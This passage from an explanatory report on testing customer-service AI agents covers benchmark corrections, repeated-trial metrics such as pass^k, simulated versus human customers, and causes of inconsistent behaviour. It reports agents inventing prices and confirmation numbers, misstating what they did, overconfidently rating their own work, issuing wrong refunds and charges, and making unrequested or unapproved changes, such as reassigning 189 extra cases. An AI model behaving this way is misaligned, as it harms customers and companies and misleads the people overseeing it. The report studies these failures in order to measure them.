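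The auditors also judged the simulated customer's instructions too vague in 31 airline tasks and 53 shop tasks. In some, the customer asked to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and only one was correct in the answer key.

Correcting the tasks changed which model looked best:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
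| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 rose from last to first among the three models after auditors corrected the answer keys, with no change to the model itself. Some of its gain may come from easier tasks, because the auditors also clarified the customers' instructions.

Researchers at Princeton University dropped faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Their leaderboard page, *Benchmark*, covers 26 of the 50 airline tasks, so each task is worth almost four percentage points. The agents on it score between 32.1% and 83.1%. Sierra has since corrected the shop, airline and phone-company tasks, and its *τ³-Bench* credits the Amazon audit and contributions from Anthropic, among others.

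These corrections make progress since 2024 harder to measure. GPT-4o scored 35.2% on the uncorrected airline tasks. If the audit is right that the ceiling on that version is 70%, scores above 80% are plausible only on a corrected one. Agents have improved a great deal, but the difference between GPT-4o's score and these later ones overstates the improvement.

Public test tasks can also leak into the agents being tested. In December 2025, Princeton's leaderboard for the original tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed every result from one agent set-up because the examples in its instructions included tasks from the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records that, even with these examples, agents in this set-up refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100, and charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. A company can avoid leaks by writing private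 tasks from its own orders and rules, although it would then have to check its own answer keys.

### Successes that break the rules

An agent can reach the correct final state and still give bad service, as the missing confirmation in the Davis task shows. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran three models on the shop and airline tasks, four times per task, and had GPT-5 read every conversation alongside the policy and the answer key.

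Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered every question. They counted a success only if the agent passed all six checks as well as the ordinary grade.

| Model | Shop, ordinary grade | Shop, all checks | Airline, ordinary grade | Airline, all checks |
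|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the business. Cao and colleagues call these corrupt successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) points out that they don't overlap with false successes, in which the task itself has failed. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the ordinary grade but lower under the stricter one. On the airline tasks, it often invented prices, flight details and confirmation numbers.

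These figures are open to doubt because a language model, GPT-5, graded both the other models and itself. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with GPT-5's judgment on about 94% to 95% of them. This is good evidence that most of the violations it reported were real, but it doesn't show how many GPT-5 missed, or whether it missed more of its own.

The stricter grade also weights all violations equally, so an agent fails for misstating a rule in passing just as it does for making a forbidden refund. A company would want to separate the two, because the first might need only a correction while the second costs money. The 27% to 78% range is best read as the share of passes that someone should review, and it applies to three models that newer ones have since overtaken.

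Some passes were accidental. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action. In some of these cases, the agent passed because the answer key required no change.

### Simulated and real customers

Simulated customers make other mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of the shop conversations they examined, and critical errors in 12%. In the phone-company tasks, where the state of the simulated phone limits what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%.

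The model playing the customer also affects the agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone comparing two agents should therefore test both with the same simulated customer, and preferably with several.

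Seshadri and colleagues then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks instead of a simulator. The researchers had picked these tasks evenly from six levels of difficulty, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With the US participants, it was 45.2%.

That small difference is the net result of larger ones in opposite directions. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had completed three times out of five with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of this, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five runs each. An agent that normally completes a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time, making the task look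 impossible.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of conversations) than with US speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A test with one simulated customer would miss the dialect gap, so a company whose customers speak different dialects should include speakers of those dialects in its trials.

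Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, all 165 shop and airline tasks, and 31 models as simulated customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and changed course when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have objected. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and found that it raised agents' success rates above the rates they achieved with human customers.

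The researchers also scored each simulated customer from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour and ratings matched those of people. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so this problem won't necessarily disappear as models improve.

Both studies are limited because their participants were only acting as customers. Someone paid to return an imaginary water bottle has less reason to get angry, give up or check the refund than someone who is really owed $54.04. So real customers may differ from simulated ones even more than these studies suggest.

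After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate things such as how efficient the agent was, how much effort it took to answer its questions and whether they would use it again. These ratings were largely unrelated to the ordinary pass-or-fail grade. An agent can make a customer repeat an order number three times and still pass because it leaves the database in the correct state, so only the customer's rating would reflect the repetition.

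## Testing whether the agent succeeds every time

Testers have to give an agent each task several times to find out whether it always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably. A score based on one try per task doesn't show which is happening.

### How pass^k works

Yao and colleagues designed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") to measure how consistently an agent succeeds. It is the chance that the agent completes the same task in all k tries. Each try starts from the same database, and the simulated customer has the same instructions, so only the conversation varies.

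Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k ("pass at k"), the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. As k grows, pass@k tends to rise, while pass^k tends to fall. Programmers use pass@k for models that write code, because automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works and the programmers can discard the rest. A shop can't discard an agent's wrong refunds in the same way, because it has already paid them.

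Suppose testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. Their estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of k tries that contain only successes. Take the customer with two open orders who wants a parcel sent to a new address. If the agent handles that request correctly in four tries out of five, there are ten ways to pick two tries, and six of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. The testers then average the results for all the tasks.

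Squaring the success rate of 4/5 would give 64%. Estimates made this way are too high on average, because a lucky set of tries raises the square by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The formula avoids this bias but requires at least k tries per task.

With few tries, the estimate for any one task can still be far from the true value. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight tries out of ten. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate on that task is 80%, that chance is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. If the agent were tested ten more times, nine successes would give an estimate of 20% and ten would give 100%. Seven or fewer, which would happen about a third of the time, would give zero.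 Over many sets of ten tries, the estimates would average about 17%, so ten tries per task can give a useful average pass^8 across a hundred tasks but tell a company very little about any one of them.

### Two agents that both score 80%

Of the two agents that each complete 80 out of 100 address changes, the steady one always fails on the 20 foreign addresses and succeeds on the other 80. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on each change.

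| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single-try score | 80% | 80% |
| pass^8 (all eight tries succeed) | 80% | 17% |
| pass@8 (at least one of eight succeeds) | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, is highest when repeated tries at the same task all succeed or all fail. If an agent completes a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the formula.

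For the steady agent, p is 1 on 80 tasks and 0 on the other 20. Both values give a consistency of 1, so its average is 1. For the erratic agent, p is 0.8 on every task, so its consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that fails every task would also score 1, so a consistency score means little without the success rate.

If customers' requests resemble the test tasks, both agents fail 20 customers in every 100, so an operator still needs the single-try score to predict the number of failures. The repeated tries show whether an agent keeps failing on the same requests.

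One round of testing is enough to find the 20 tasks the steady agent fails, and the operator can then work on the causes one at a time. But a customer who gets a wrong answer will get it again on the next attempt, so the operator can't rely on retries.

The erratic agent can succeed in a demonstration and still have a one-in-five chance of failing the next customer with the same request. Two airline passengers in identical circumstances could get different decisions on a refund, which Rabanser and colleagues warn could harm the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. Trying again usually works with this agent, but it is safe only for actions that just read information, such as looking up a parcel, because a second attempt at a refund might pay the customer twice.

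### Repeated tries on the banking tasks

Real agents fall between these two. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of the τ-bench shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to complete every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. It was evidently dependable on some tasks and unpredictable on many others.

The results from the simulated bank are more recent. Shi and colleagues gave each model four tries at each of the 97 tasks, so pass^4 is the share of tasks that a model completed all four times. The table also includes GPT-5.5, which Sierra tested later in 2026.

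| Model | How it found the bank's rules | Single try | All four tries | Tasks completed all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Command line | 25.5% | 9.3% | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Search by meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Command line | 22.4% | 10.3% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Command line | 20.6% | 4.1% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Given the right documents | 39.7% | 26.8% | 26 |
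| GPT-5.5 | Choice of methods | 37.4% | 20.6% | 20 |

The success rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by less than two percentage points on a single try, but Claude completed ten tasks on all four tries, while Gemini did so on only four tasks. A buyer who looked only at single-try scores would have missed this difference in consistency.

Sierra reports that pass^4, the share of tasks an agent completes in all four tries, more than doubled from 9.3% in March to 20.6% for GPT-5.5. The 9.3% comes from the March set-up with the best single-try score. GPT-5.2 had already reached 13.4% that month using search by meaning, and GPT-5.5's score is about 50% higher than that earlier best. With search by meaning, GPT-5.2 completed 54% as many tasks in all four tries as in an average single try. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 55%. GPT-5.5 is clearly better at the tasks, but these figures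 don't show that it is more consistent on the ones it can do.

Claude Opus 4.5 was much more consistent when it didn't have to search for documents. When it searched with the command line, its score fell from 24.7% for a single try to 9.3% for succeeding on all four tries, a drop of more than 60%. When it was given the right documents, its score fell by only about a third. A bank could therefore make an agent more reliable by improving how it finds the rules, without changing the model.

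By December, the best single-try score on these tasks had reached 51.3%. An agent with that score could have a pass^4 anywhere from 7% to 51%, depending on how consistently it fails the same tasks.

Newer models still give uneven results in other kinds of work. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), which tests agents on data analysis, gave them three tries at each task. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% but all three times on only 31%. It was even less steady on a group labelled "stop", whereas Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on those tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded either all three times or never on each "stop" task. A company can't assume that a model that is steady at one kind of work will be steady at another.

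### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated tries under identical conditions don't show how an agent copes when customers phrase the same request differently or company systems break down, as happens in real service. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University also tested for both. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 airline tasks that had passed an audit for errors. For comparison, they used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which general-purpose assistants search the web, read files and run code.

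Each model attempted every task five times. The twelve metrics cover all four parts of reliability, and each runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Part | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated tries all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses each type of action about equally often in every run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How few edits would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
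| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and other resource use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal success rate |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and field names change |
| Robustness | Rewording | The same ratio when the request has the same meaning but different words |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
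| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets a higher confidence score than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the worst violation was, on average, in tasks with a violation |

GPT-4o wrote five reworded versions of each request in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and missing capitals. Software introduced faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls. It also changed details of the environment, such as the format of a flight time, from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

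The predictability metrics use a confidence score from 0 to 100, which each agent gave after finishing a task. An agent can be well calibrated without having good discrimination. For example, an agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which conversations an employee should check.

For the safety metrics, GPT-4o also searched the conversations for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missed identity checks, exposed personal data and cases where a customer talked the agent into breaking a rule.

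The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcome consistency makes up one third of the consistency score, and therefore one ninth of the total. That seems too little for customer service, where customers care far more about whether the refund arrives than about whether the agent looked up the booking before or after the fare rules. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective and encourage companies to look at the ones that matter most for their own uses.

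### What improved in two years

Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency may be easier in customer service because the agent has a fixed set of tools and rules, while an assistant on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. They add that differences between the two tests could also explain the result.

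Outcome consistency remained modest, even in the latest models. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study attributes this to larger models having more ways to tackle a task, which makes them vary more between runs. But a model that fails the same tasks every time also gets a high consistency score, so consistency is a poor reason to buy a smaller model.

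Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures for that metric are best taken from the 2026 version from ICML, a machine-learning conference. In their summary of the earlier draft, which covered 14 models, Rabanser and colleagues called their findings "tentative at this stage".

Testing each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent's true score is 0.36, but it would average about 0.49 in such a test. An agent with a 50% chance on every task has a true score of 0, but would average 0.2. This happens because the results of five tries rarely match the underlying odds exactly, and any departure from an even split looks like consistency. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than as exact measures of consistency.

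Rewording a request generally lowered success rates more than technical faults or changed data formats did. In an earlier set of results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, for 13 agents on the same 26 airline tasks, seven agents did no worse when tools failed. With reworded requests, the middle-ranked agent kept 93% of its normal success rate and the worst kept 74%. The only agent that did no worse with reworded requests was also the least accurate, and its normal success rate of 32.1% left less room for a drop.

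In the ICML version, most leading models handled reworded airline requests well, and the pronounced drops in performance were on GAIA. A customer who writes "get me on an earlier plane" instead of "change my flight" still needs the same few tool calls, so the agent has fewer chances to make a mistake. This is encouraging for customer service, but GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and they may be easier to understand than messages from real customers.

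The finding about technical faults is less certain, because the test may have been too easy. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiments ran that way, only about one fault in ten, or 2% of all tool calls, reached the agent as an error.

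Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, passed error messages directly to the agent and found that faults mattered more than in the Princeton study. The test was small. It ran two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 20 tasks that included customer support and online shopping, with two tries in each condition. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta reworded the requests and added distracting details or corrections. Faults reduced performance by a similar amount, 7.5% for one agent design and 10% for another. A company should therefore test its agent with its own systems' real error messages, and should not take the Princeton study's near-perfect scores as proof that outages are harmless.

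Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. On the airline tasks, however, overconfidence was still severe, and most models' confidence scores barely indicated which tasks had failed. Only the scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 distinguished successes from failures, and only modestly. With the other models, a company that handed conversations to a human whenever the agent reported low confidence would miss most of the failures, because those agents were usually confident when they were wrong.

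Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation in every model was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that even occasional ones, such as showing one customer's data to another, can do enough harm to keep a company from using an agent. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the study lists as a limitation.

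Each model also ran in only one set-up per test. Where possible, the researchers turned off randomness in the model's choice of words. Companies often leave some randomness on, so their agents may be less consistent than the ones in the study.

### Whether better models make reliability testing unnecessary

One objection is that separate reliability tests are redundant because models will become reliable as they become more capable. A model that completed every task would be perfectly consistent, and a confidence score of 100% would always be accurate.

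Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is perfect. Current agents fall well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ as the steady and erratic agents do. An agent that does well on a test can also lose much of its accuracy when customers word their requests differently.

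The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply suggests. A high success rate guarantees a minimum level of consistency, because there are too few failures to spread across many tasks. Consistency is at that minimum when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task.

| Single-try score | Lowest possible pass^8 | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.36 |
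| 95% | 66% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.996 |

Repeating each task adds a lot of information when an agent's single-try score is 80%, but very little when it is 99%. A company whose agent really completes 99% of address changes can therefore spend its testing budget elsewhere. Repeated tries are still essential on the banking tasks, where the best agent completes about half.

The same argument doesn't work for robustness or safety. A score of 99% on clearly worded requests doesn't guarantee any level of performance on badly worded ones, and it doesn't limit how much harm the remaining 1% can do. Harm is harder to test for than poor handling of badly worded requests, because serious mistakes can be rare.

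### Damage that a single test run misses

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested whether one trial run is enough to find out if an agent will do damage. The August study covered nine models and 2,128 runs on 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT-support systems. Each model attempted most tasks 8 times and some 16 or 32 times.

After every run, ordinary software compared the whole database with its starting state and checked each change against a list of what the task allowed. Damage meant a change outside the task that the company could not properly undo, such as deleting another case's service record or going ahead with a change that needed a board's approval. An incomplete job didn't count. In one run, an agent that was supposed to reassign certain support cases also reassigned 189 others.

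No model caused damage every time it attempted a given task, so a single run often showed no damage. Among the four models that Khurdi used to develop the test, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these combinations would have shown no damage 80% of the time.

For three models not used to design the test, the figure was 57.5%. Khurdi does not treat this as confirmation, because it comes from only five combinations and he had set a minimum of eight in advance. Both figures also leave out damage too rare to appear in the runs, which a single trial would be even more likely to miss.

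More capable models did damage on fewer tasks. The smallest model did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, while the four most capable did so on one each. Claude Opus 4.6, one of those four, completed that task correctly in 27 of 32 runs and did damage in the other five. Running the task once would have missed the problem 84% of the time.

The number of runs a company needs follows from the damage rate. If an agent does damage with probability q on each run, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. For a company that wants a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once, this gives:

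| Damage rate per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 16% (Claude Opus 4.6 on its one bad task) | 18 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A company could easily run 18 simulated conversations for each type of write action. Running 2,995 of each would be slow and expensive.

Running a test more times won't help if it checks the wrong thing. The simulated company's built-in pass-or-fail check looked only at the records the task was supposed to change. On the approval task, the three models from outside the development group did damage in 20 runs, and the check marked 18 of those runs as successes. τ-bench compares the whole database, so it would be much better at catching such stray changes.

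Khurdi wrote the tasks to produce damage that was frequent but not certain, so the study cannot show how often agents do damage in ordinary service. It also used a single simulated company and kept some randomness in the models' choice of words. No task failed every time, but the three outside models produced only five damaging combinations, so up to 45% of such combinations elsewhere could still fail on every run. These limits don't affect the arithmetic of missed damage, which applies to any agent whose mistakes are intermittent. Khurdi concludes that companies should check each irreversible action when the agent attempts it, because a test that finds no damage can't guarantee that the next run will be safe.

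## Finding out why the same request gets different treatment

Repeated tests can show that an agent sometimes handles the same request well and sometimes badly, but not why. To find the cause, engineers can replay a failed conversation and change one part of it at a time. If the failure disappears when they change only the customer's wording, for example, the order database probably isn't the cause.

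When an agent treats the same request differently, the cause may lie outside the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, distinguishes five sources of variation: the model's random choice of words, the servers that run it, the text it receives, the software that interprets its output, and the company systems that respond. One failed conversation can involve several of these.

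### How to replay a conversation

Engineers need more than a chat transcript to replay a request. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the complete input the model received, its output, every tool call and result, any retries, and every update to the agent's stored information. Without the complete input, an engineer can't tell whether the model misapplied a rule or never received it.

The replay then has four steps:

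1. Compare the failed trajectory with a successful one and find the first step where they differ in substance. A different greeting doesn't count, but a different tool or order number does.
2. Restore the records to their state at that moment, in a copy of the database. Saved tool results are not always enough, because the model may make a call this time that it didn't make before.
3. Run the step many times with nothing changed, to find out how often it fails.
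4. Change one thing, run it the same number of times, and compare the failure rates.

| Change | Likely cause if failures become rarer |
|---|---|
| Turn off random sampling | Random choice of words |
| Process the request alone, with sampling off | Numerical differences between batches |
| Reword the customer's message | Sensitivity to wording, or an unclear request |
| Remove a tool that resembles the right one | Confusion between tools |
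| Put the relevant rules in the input | Failure to find the policy |
| Shorten the earlier conversation but keep its facts | Losing track |
| Remove the customer's mistaken claim | Giving way to the customer |
| Correct a record or add a missing tool | Gaps in the company's software |

A small number of runs can mislead. An agent might fail six of 20 runs before a change and one of 20 after it, but a gap at least that large would occur about 9% of the time even if the change had no effect. Running each version 100 times would give a much clearer answer, and replaying a single step takes little compute.

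### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how often lower-scoring tokens get picked. At temperature T, the probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all tokens.

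Hydari and Iqbal give a simplified example in which a support agent has four possible next steps:

| Next step | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

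At temperature 1, two customers with the same problem could get different treatment because the model chooses each token partly at random. The first difference then affects everything after it, since the model's input includes its own earlier output and the results of its tool calls. In the saved trajectories, the model's input is identical up to the point where the outputs diverge.

To measure the effect of random token selection, engineers can run the same input repeatedly at the normal temperature, then do the same at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Some model providers also let a company fix the seed, the starting number for the random draws, but may not guarantee identical results.

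Temperature zero makes an agent more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. If the right step in the example is to ask a clarifying question, the agent would ask about one time in seven at temperature 1 and never at temperature zero. Turning off the randomness is still useful for diagnosis, even if the company leaves it on in normal service.

### Differences that remain at temperature zero

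A model can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they do far more additions for every token.

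The order of addition changes because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up the additions differently for different sizes, as *LLM-42* (2026) also explains. The same message can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight, although no information passes between customers.

According to a summary posted on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. When the researchers kept the order of addition the same regardless of the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

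These tiny differences matter only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices that a small model made when it processed requests one at a time and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices, or 0.19%, and in all 62 the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

Even a low chance of change per token adds up over a long answer. If each token has an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 400-token answer has a 53% chance of at least one change. In customer service, most changes would be harmless, such as "your lamp" instead of "the lamp". The harmful ones occur when the model gives two actions almost equal probability.

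Engineers should therefore count how often the tool call changes between quiet and busy periods, and ignore changes in wording. They should also test inputs of several lengths. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching affected more than half of the score comparisons for inputs of 256 tokens but none for inputs of 512. A company that tested only the longer inputs would wrongly conclude it didn't have the problem.

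More precise arithmetic prevented all token changes in their tests, but it needs about twice the memory and computing power. They also trained small models to prefer one token more decisively. On a set of maths problems, this reduced the share of answers changed by batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, but the training made the models 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate. If an agent is almost equally likely to choose a refund or a handoff, a clearer rule about refunds would probably help more than either remedy.

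### Wording and unclear requests

Customers' wording can change which action gets the highest score, and rewording requests generally lowered success rates in the Princeton tests. A company can measure this by writing ten versions of a request and running each ten times. Wording is a cause only if the results differ more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version.

Unlike a reworded request, which still has a single correct interpretation, an ambiguous request has several, so different runs may reasonably take different paths. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested both clear and ambiguous requests for office work such as sending emails, scheduling meetings and checking stock. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the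 models.

Yagubyan measured whether the agents used the same tools in the same order, and filled in the same details, from one run to the next. On a scale where 1 means every run matched, the average score was 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for details. Ambiguous requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", lowered the score for details from 0.72 to 0.52. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps, so those are the first steps to inspect.

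Yagubyan concludes that clearer requests improve consistency more than changing the model does. The evidence is weak, because the study reports the two effects on different scales. When they are converted to the same scale, each accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in details. The study also used older models, and it ran them at temperature 1, so it can't separate sampling from other causes. Still, a company can ask customers which order they mean without buying a better model.

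### The wrong tool or the wrong order

A model can easily confuse tools with similar descriptions, such as the shop's two tools for changing an address. A call to the wrong tool and a call with the wrong order number both look valid in a trajectory, so engineers have to compare each call with what the customer asked for.

A company should measure these errors separately, because they can have different consequences. Yagubyan found that agents completed 90.2% of tasks correctly when they used tools consistently, but only 61.2% when they did not. Differences in the details were not clearly related to success. Many were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

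That finding doesn't apply to order numbers or refund amounts, where any difference matters. A company should require these fields to match exactly and ignore variation in free text, such as the wording of a note. It should not compare the agent's final messages word for word, because fewer than 5% of them matched in Yagubyan's tests.

An agent can also choose the right tool before it has checked the facts. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a refund on a duplicate charge. The agent has to confirm that this charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. If it looks up a different charge for the same amount, it may still refund the right one by luck.

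Lin and colleagues wrote 656 cases, 112 of them about customer and policy operations, and tested five models, each with two versions of the surrounding software. In cases that called for one action, when agents attempted an action, they did so before completing the required checks 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and software. When they finished the checks first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded in at least 93% of runs. The agents mostly failed because they acted too early, and rarely because they couldn't carry out the action.

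These rates come from a strict standard. In cases with one action, the agent had to make six or seven specific lookups on average, and skipping any of them counted as acting too early. Human reviewers checked 300 trajectories and disagreed with the software's verdict in only five. For a company, the useful measure is the share of changes to records that the agent makes without reading the record first.

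The same study shows why it isn't enough to ask a model whether an action would be correct. For 100 of the cases, the researchers gave three of the combinations all the evidence and a valid action to approve. These combinations judged 95% to 99% of the actions correctly, but completed only 28% to 52% of the same cases when they had to find the evidence and carry out the action themselves. Part of this gap comes from the strict standard, since most of the gaps were much smaller in a separate test that graded only the decision and supplied a proposed action either way.

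### Rules spread over many documents

When a company has too many rules to fit in the model's instructions, the agent has to search for them, and it can miss a rule or apply two rules in the wrong order. One task in Sierra's simulated bank combines a disputed transaction with a request for a higher credit limit. The two policies affect each other, so an agent that follows each one correctly can still fail if it handles the requests in the wrong order.

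In Sierra's analysis of thousands of banking trajectories, Shi and colleagues found that the weakest agents searched once at the start and then relied on what they had found. Stronger agents searched again when the conversation changed. For example, if a customer grew more frustrated, GPT-5.5 would look up the right procedure for escalating the case.

Whether the agent opened every document it needed before acting is a better measure of quality than how many searches it made. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, yet it completed more tasks because its searches were more precise. Engineers can also rerun a failed task with the right documents in the input. If the agent now succeeds, the company should improve its search or put related rules on one page. If it still fails, the problem is how it applies the rules.

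Many models also took the right action and then another that nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer wanted only a replacement card. Sierra doesn't report how often this happened, but a company can count the write actions that match neither a request nor a confirmation from the customer. An extra fraud dispute is more serious than an extra search because it changes the customer's account.

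### Long conversations

In a long conversation, the surrounding software may leave out or shorten older messages before sending the text to the model. If the software drops an address the customer gave earlier, the model can't use that address. Even when the model receives the whole conversation, it may use an address the customer has since corrected. The typical signs in a trajectory are a question the customer has already answered and a tool call that contains an outdated detail.

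The saved input shows which of these happened. If the correct address is missing, the company's software removed it. If it is present, engineers can replay the step with a short conversation that contains the same facts. They can also test the same request after four messages and again after 20.

An agent may fail more often in long conversations only because more steps give it more chances to make a mistake. An agent with a constant 2% chance of error at each step would make at least one error in 33% of 20-step tasks. To find out whether the agent is also losing track, engineers can check whether the error rate per step rises as the conversation gets longer.

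The evidence is indirect. In the banking trajectories, weaker models kept to their original plan after a customer added important information, such as a medical emergency. In Lin and colleagues' cases that required a chain of actions, agents carried out at least one action but failed to complete the chain correctly in 12% to 33% of runs. These results show that agents have trouble with changes of plan and multi-step tasks, but not that conversation length is the cause.

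### Customers who are mistaken

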